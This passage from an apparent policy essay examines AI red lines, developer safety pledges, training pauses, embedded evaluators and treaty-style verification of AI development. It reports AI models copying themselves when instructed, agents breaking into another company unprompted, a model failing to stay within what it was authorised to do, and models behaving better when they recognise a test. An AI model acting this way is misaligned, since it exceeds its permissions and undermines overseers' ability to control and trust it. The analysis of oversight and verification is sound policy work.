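An outside observer could not reliably recognise a breach of any red line on AI development. The clearest lines concern images and chatbots, where the harms matter a great deal to victims but are not what most worries people who fear losing control of AI. Self-replication is easy to recognise when it happens, but the proposals forbid building a system capable of it, and only a test can show whether a system has that ability. The ban has to cover the ability because a ban on the act alone would take effect only after a copy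 had escaped.

This may be why most of the proposals demand verification. The Beijing scientists wanted audits, the *Global Call* proposes an inspectorate, and the Norwegian and Finnish initiative mentions an institution that could make verification possible. The Paris Call's preamble lists verification among the matters that need urgent results. The Superintelligence statement doesn't mention verification or any other means of enforcement. None of the signatories argued that disgrace would be enough. They would rely on it only by default, in the years between a ban and the start of inspections.

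### Objections and replies

CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports, and it sets no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself how much danger is too much. The Élysée gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that voluntary standards without regulatory follow-up had failed before. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argues that an agency like the one for atomic energy should set common red lines and check compliance, because companies and governments are bound to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

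Macron answered, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that accepting the Paris principles should become a condition of market access. This is the most promising reply, and the Beijing scientists and Aguirre independently proposed the same sanction. A company that lost its European customers would suffer far more than embarrassment. In the earlier model, that would raise S, the penalty for exposure, even if nobody felt disgust. But no government has yet turned the suggestion into law, a market ban would not deter an intelligence agency, and enforcing one would still require finding out who had cheated.

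Weak texts can also grow stronger, as the 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells did, but the Paris Call is less specific than that declaration was. Because the declaration banned a particular weapon, people could name the rule Germany had evaded when it released gas in 1915. If a developer released a dangerous model with a published evaluation and a working off switch, the Paris signatories would have little to accuse it of.

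The texts that do forbid things are vague in places. The Beijing statement forbids AI systems to increase their power "unduly". The *Global Call* depends on phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "significantly improving themselves", and a company's lawyers could work on either for a long time. Its organisers reply that experts and diplomats have to settle the definitions, and that the same six areas of concern came up independently at each of their workshops:

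- help with weapons of mass destruction;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- the safety of children.

It is easier to agree on topics than on limits, and people who attend workshops on AI red lines probably agree with each other more than governments do. A better defence of vague red lines is that the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention is also vague, and it has lasted for fifty years. But the convention's members share an idea of what a peaceful laboratory is for, and there is no comparable shared idea yet of how much self-improvement is normal for an AI company.

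Developers may already have crossed some of these lines. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two openly available models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten attempts, and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The title overstates the result, because the models were told to copy themselves and did so on a machine that the researchers controlled, with no security to get past. Whether they crossed the Beijing line is unclear, because its vague wording leaves open whether telling a model to copy itself counts as human approval.

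In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone asking them to. That comes close to the autonomous cyberattack that the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out, although their red line also requires serious financial loss. The governments that signed the Call for Control mentioned such break-ins in it but named no rule that the break-ins had violated, because there wasn't one.

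People often ban the use of a weapon after seeing it used, as they did with gas in 1925, after the First World War. A late ban on developing an AI capability would have to either make developers give up something they already own and sell, or move the red line above the best existing model. Moving the line would be easier, but developers would then expect it to move again.

The *Global Call* cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as precedents for an agreement without the United States and China, because smaller countries and campaigners secured both treaties without the major military powers. These precedents are weaker than they look, since five of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear one. A coalition of middle-sized countries could still influence AI, because it contains a large share of the customers.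 The *Global Call* also cites the treaty banning biological weapons as proof that rivals can cooperate at the height of the Cold War, but the superpowers finished that treaty during a thaw, after the United States had already decided that it did not want the weapons.

Red lines can have little effect even when almost every government has accepted them. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China was one of them, and its authorities have continued to use facial recognition to watch the public on an enormous scale. The recommendation is not binding, and no government has faced noticeable consequences for ignoring it.

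### The end-2026 deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not met the deadline set by the *Global Call*. No international agreement on red lines exists, with or without enforcement.

The organisers had also described smaller steps that might lead to one. States were to endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July was to produce a clear, verifiable list. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. The Delhi hosts arranged the summit programme around seven "chakras", and CeSIA criticised the result in an article whose title translates as "Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI". The leaders who signed in September agreed to explore an institution, not to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly could still pass a resolution before the end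 of December, but no draft that would open talks on red lines is publicly known.

The campaign helped change what leaders talk about. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, against three in 2017. Most of that increase probably owes more to the break-ins and the spread of AI than to any petition. Governments can also talk for years without agreeing on a rule. They have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended those talks to 2028. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked for his framework within a year. It will not be a treaty, and if governments meet his deadline, it will arrive in November 2027.

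## What AI developers promised and what they did

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that is the closest thing to an agreed ban on building a dangerous AI model. No inspector checks whether they keep it, so their conduct since then is a fair test of how much reputation restrains AI developers.

### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the companies that signed the commitments at the summit. They include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, the framework had to state when a risk would become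 intolerable and how the company would stay below that point. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to a UK government press release.

That promise covers building a model as well as releasing it, so it is a development norm. But unlike members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who at least share one rule, each company sets its own threshold and judges its own safeguards. A company can therefore keep its promise by setting the threshold high or by deciding its safeguards are good enough.

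More companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. By that count, the other eight had not published one ten months after the deadline.

Some of the twelve developers were slow. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had kept them, and no penalty followed.

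Outside evaluators have given AI developers low marks. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks did not name a capability at which the company would pause development, which was a central part of the Seoul promise. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and five other developers grades in the D range. Both groups want stricter rules and may grade harshly, but anyone can read a framework and check whether it says when the company would stop.

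### What each policy says about a rival

The three best-known frameworks all make some allowance for competitors who take fewer precautions.

| Developer | When it promises to hold back | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | When it has a significant lead | Makes no promise to pause |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Before release at its "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | May relax its requirements after announcing the change |
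| Google DeepMind, framework as revised in 2025 | When a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | May make its own precautions depend on what others adopt |

Anthropic has changed the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, as Semafor reported. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company remains a Seoul signatory, and its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. Anthropic could answer that its models' risks have never exceeded its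 thresholds, and nobody has the authority to rule on that.

Under the exception in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company can relax a requirement only after it confirms that the danger has really changed, says publicly what it is doing, and judges that relaxing it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so these terms may not last.

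The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for some dangers. If amateurs can already learn from one model how to make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little risk. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. If each badly controlled system had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster (an invented number), a second system would raise the total risk from 5 percent to almost 10 percent.

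The exceptions resemble the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which released a government from its promise if an enemy used gas first. An army could see that gas had landed on its troops, but a developer usually has to guess what safeguards its rivals use in private, and it has a commercial reason to guess that they are poor.

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because large developers must publish a framework and follow it or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote a separate document for that law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a company will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real". Lawyers would advise almost any company to promise as little as possible in a document that can get it fined, so the most ambitious promises stay in the document that no state can enforce.

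### Restraint in release and in development

Developers held back several times in 2026. Some of these steps kept a capability from customers, while others delayed its creation.

| When | Developer | Step | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | Release |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Development |
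| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Development |
| September | OpenAI | Kept GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers | Release |
| September | OpenAI | Halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Development |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed the next model's main training by at least six weeks | Development |

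GPT-6 Astra is the best case for studying a written threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyber security, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. It classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The ordinary version refuses advanced hacking requests.

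The process took less than four weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run four days before it announced the Critical rating. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but the company that judged them also wanted to sell the model.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This was a commercial sacrifice, but a developer can still use a withheld model internally, where it may be most valuable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's 2026 models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

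In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If those employees are right, withholding releases will widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see. A norm against release could then appear to hold while developers privately built whatever they liked.

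Government pressure also took models off the market. In June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary put both under export controls because Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral reported that Anthropic considered the problem minor but had to switch off both models worldwide for about two weeks. No company pledge has removed a product from sale so quickly. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training models.

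### What the training pauses cost

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring continues to need that extra computing after a pause ends, so it may be a better sign of commitment than the pause.

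Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company can stop some kinds of training and continue others.

Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage that gives a model its general abilities. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it was mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more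 than a few months apart.

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits it will make up for some of the lost time.

A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work supposedly done instead. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the author believes something was postponed. But he points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the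 day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research qualifies. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait matters most if AI makes training very fast. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a developer to about 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four.

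### Did the pledges cause the restraint?

The best evidence that AI developers kept their promises comes from before the crisis of 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. No law required either step. But each company's written threshold required staff to check before launch whether a model had crossed it, and publicly ignoring the answer would have embarrassed the company. The same pressures probably contributed to OpenAI's caution with Astra.

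Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way that promises spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is stigma working through the job market, but the only source is Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the account flatters his company. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to exert this influence.

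The timing of the changes supports the other reading, that developers weaken pledges when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise to pause did not constrain it in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds. It removed the promise in 2026, when keeping it could have meant falling behind. A few months later it paused some training anyway, so the old policy text did not cause that pause.

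Self-interest explains much of what developers did. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits and investigations, and one that lets a thief copy its model loses its most valuable property. Anthropic would have wanted to prevent theft even if nobody had written a safety framework. OpenAI's September halt is harder to explain this way, because it stopped far more work than a single faulty training run seemed to require. But alarm at what the agents had done is at least as likely to have caused the halt as the wording of a policy.

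The pledges seem to have made developers add safeguards to products, but they have done much less to stop development. The pauses with a stated length lasted between two and six weeks, short enough for a developer to keep its competitive position. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. A company that treated a capability as taboo would not need to weigh the benefits of building it.

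### Evaluators by invitation

In September, after the break-ins, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the offer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally and from its own procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

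Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less to gain from an alarming report than a charity would.

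METR is a better test of independence, because it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrival on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal tools, and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in agreed categories, such as customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that if METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. Anthropic normally keeps the design of its models from the evaluators, because they may also work with its competitors.

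Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its paperwork. Mowshowitz thinks the developers have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

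Still, six outside evaluators working inside a company make a secret project harder to hide. Iraq and the Soviet Union never invited outsiders to work in their laboratories. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a developer that decided to break a ban could keep the evaluators away from the project or end their access.

The White House accord of 29 September asks for something similar. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal duties. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's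 *US AI accord*.

The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in the respect that matters most here. In May 2024, when the danger was more remote, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all promised not to build a model they could not make safe. The accord they signed in 2026 calls for companies to find and fix problems, but none of its four layers includes that promise.

### The calls for binding limits

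On 30 November the leaders of several developers asked governments to restrain them. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen described the statements as begging. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or releases. He wrote that voluntary steps were not enough because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

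In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They said that OpenAI had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost". They also described the assurance problem, saying that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

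OpenAI has suggested measuring the limit by perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. Developers would agree not to go below some score until they had better ways to monitor what their models were doing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that Pachocki published, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further leaps between 0.68 and 0.70. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model gives the correct next piece a geometric average probability of about 40 percent at 0.91, 47 percent at 0.76 and 50 percent at 0.69.

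A numerical limit avoids arguments about what counts as superintelligence, but Pachocki lists several serious flaws. Companies train and test on different data, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its score. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the test. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the idea. A limit of 0.70 could guide an auditor, but breaking it would be unlikely to arouse much disgust, and the same is true of a cap on the size of training runs.

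David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that only large companies can afford. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue at this year's rate, but would exceed the entire revenue of many start-ups.

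Sacks has a point about audits, but his argument is weaker against a ceiling on capability. A ceiling stops the leading developer first and lets its rivals catch up, so incumbents should not want one unless they set it just beyond what they have already built. Exempting small developers would also answer much of his objection. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to test new models, with an exemption for start-ups. Such an exemption would leave a gap, because a small company can adapt a powerful model that someone else has published.

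Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only lenient rules would take the opposite positions. But he supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticized Hassabis's proposal for starting with voluntary testing. He noted that comparable international bodies in finance had worked because members who ignored their standards faced real consequences. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. He added that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be doing something.

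Companies may ask for binding limits partly because they expect not to get them. Calling for regulation wins approval from staff and the public, and it does not restrict the companies until a legislature acts. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. But a company that wanted only approval would have little reason to delay its own training, reveal its internal measurements or let METR's staff into its offices.

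## What verification would add

The developers that asked for binding rules in 2026 also complained that they could not see what their rivals were doing. Inspections might change that, but a law without them would not. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to how much inspections could change, because it resembles the Biological Weapons Convention but includes them.

### What inspectors did for the chemical ban

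The convention's clearest success is the destruction of its members' declared weapons. Inspectors listed the munitions, then stayed at each destruction plant while it operated, watching on closed-circuit television and checking the records, as the OPCW describes. American workers destroyed the last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, as OPCW (2023) confirmed. Members also declared 97 production plants in 14 countries, then destroyed 74 and converted the rest to peaceful work.

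Devereaux would say the owners no longer wanted their chemical weapons, and he may be right. But the United States and Russia each gave up tens of thousands of tonnes without having to rely on the other's word, an assurance that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never had.

Inspectors also made 200 visits to civilian chemical sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were to sites handling the most dangerous chemicals on the convention's lists, and 130 were to ordinary plants making unlisted chemicals. By past counts, roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so an average site could expect a visit about once in 25 years. A government would be foolish to make nerve agent in a declared factory anyway. The visits mainly force a cheating government to work elsewhere,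 which costs more and means more people know about it.

Syria hid part of its programme in this way. It declared 26 sites after joining in 2013, and inspectors soon began reporting gaps in its account. They eventually listed 26 issues and had settled only seven by March 2026. They suspect that more than 100 other places played a part in the programme. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

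Inspectors knew early on that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them was in power. The team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks was created in 2018 and first entered Syria in February 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

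Inspectors can miss things even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the inspectors postponed their visit because the area was unsafe. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria promised to investigate.

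Inspections designed to find an army's stockpile are also unlikely to detect the tiny amount an assassin needs. By September 2017, inspectors had verified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in England. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that laboratories can also make. The convention bans its use as a weapon, whatever its origin, but routine inspections would have had little chance of finding it.

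Routine inspections don't cover the tear gas that Ukraine accuses Russia of using. Members must declare the riot control agents they hold but don't have to let inspectors check the stocks, so the OPCW cannot confirm that only the police use them.

The OPCW's staff also cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's suspected site, but none is known to have done so. A member that demanded one would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and the accused member might demand an inspection in return.

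Inspectors also depend on governments for money. OPCW members had failed to pay about 20 million euros in 2026, a quarter of the organisation's budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The director-general asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, TASS reported.

### Why the strongest systems had weaker predecessors

Nuclear arms control has a longer record of inspection. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined treaties that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. This record would not include failures that nobody has discovered.

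Weaker verification systems have failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the system. Under the stronger rules, inspectors can investigate suspected undeclared sites much more easily, often after a tip from an intelligence agency.

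Inspection complements informal detection. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Exiles with a political cause are easy to dismiss, as happened to the émigré newspaper that first reported the Sverdlovsk deaths. Inspectors turned the exiles' claim into a finding that other governments could act on.

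Baker also notes that the strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspections of nuclear energy began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where they had more to lose. Baker concludes that governments should build a limited system for AI early, so that they can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

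The biological treaty shows the risk of starting without inspections, because the negotiators of its failed protocol had to create the entire system at once.

### Inspection needs a penalty behind it

The penalty for being caught is sometimes small. In the earlier model, a developer gains hV − K − pS by cheating. Suppose again that the capability is worth 1,000 if held openly, that a fifth of this value survives secrecy, and that hiding it reduces the gain by 10. The developer then gains 190 before any penalty. The table shows the remaining gain at different chances of exposure.

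| Penalty (S) | Gain if p = 0.3 | Gain if p = 0.8 | Gain if exposure is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 175 | 150 | 140 |
| 250 | 115 | −10 | −60 |

Inspection cannot deter the developer if the penalty is below 190, even if exposure is certain, so a penalty of 50 is still too small. With a penalty of 250, the break-even chance of exposure is 0.76, so the developer cheats when the chance is 0.3 and stops when inspectors raise it to 0.8.

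The larger penalty could be the loss of the capability instead of a fine. If exposure forced the developer to give up the capability, the developer would lose the 200 that it is worth in secret, on top of the original 50. This works only if inspectors find the violation before the developer has profited from it, so detection needs to be early as well as likely.

Even with verification, someone would still have to force the developer to give up the capability. The IAEA can only report a violation, and governments decide what to do about it. Stigma helps bring about a penalty, because governments agree on sanctions more easily, and companies cut off a customer more readily, when they regard the violation as disgraceful. If governments don't agree, a finding may achieve little. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it and kept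 the missile, and the treaty ended in 2019.

The model holds the developer's trust in its rivals fixed, so it understates one benefit of inspection. In the earlier example of a capability worth 100, a company obeyed the ban as long as it put the chance that a rival was cheating below one in eight. Inspections that reassured the company would help even if the penalty stayed the same.

Inspections can also end when relations between governments worsen. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check on site that the other was complying.

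### What checking AI development could involve

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore record who buys the chips and where they go, require owners to declare large data centres, and send inspectors to count what is there. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of such visits would be similar to or lower than what governments already pay for nuclear inspections. Data centre locations may be sensitive, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

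Inspectors who have counted the chips still need to know what the chips computed. Baker relies on a method proposed by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in 2023. Chips would save occasional fingerprints of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the computation and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A false record would probably fail this check. Inspectors could do this work on machines that both sides trusted, so they would not have to take the model away.

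Checking chips and records can show that a training run stayed within a size limit, but not what the finished model can do. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, as the evaluators now working inside Anthropic are supposed to do. A rule against helping people make biological weapons would depend heavily on such tests, while a rule on the size of training runs could rely mostly on chips and records.

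Governments could start registering large data centres fairly soon, since companies already know what they own, but methods that reveal what the chips are doing without exposing trade secrets are less advanced. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside the chips to interviews and whistleblower programmes, but warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

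Outside evaluation has moved faster, but it still lacks agreed standards. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help developing tools to slow automated research, which suggests that adequate tools did not yet exist.

### The case that nothing less will do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft of a verified ban. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the size at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Several models publicly available in 2025 took four or five times the 10^24 limit to train.

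The coalition would use sales records, intelligence, power consumption and short-notice inspections to find existing chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The limit is this low to make prohibited training slow. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to complete a training run of the prohibited size. They would need only about a week to reach the size that requires monitoring, so a small group of hidden chips could still do some training that the coalition was supposed to see.

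Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because a limit on computing becomes less effective as those methods improve. It would enforce the rules with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting a forbidden project.

Scher and colleagues think this much is necessary because a halt by only some countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Many researchers would dispute that figure, but the reasoning about cheats doesn't depend on it.

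If a single secret project could cause the disaster, a ban needs nearly perfect compliance. If ten developers each had a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 40 percent. The biological weapons treaty survived Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons program, because other countries' restraint was still worthwhile. A taboo that deterred most developers would be a success against germ weapons, but it would not be enough to prevent the danger that worries Scher and colleagues.

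The scheme is weakest on research. Chip monitoring is supposed to show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, but recursive self-improvement may consist largely of existing models doing research. The draft relies on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers to police research, so even this strict proposal depends on informal detection for one of the capabilities that matter most.

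They acknowledge other drawbacks. The agreement would forgo useful AI, leak some sensitive information, give up the American lead and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, so they also set out stages leading up to the full agreement.

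### Measures short of inspection

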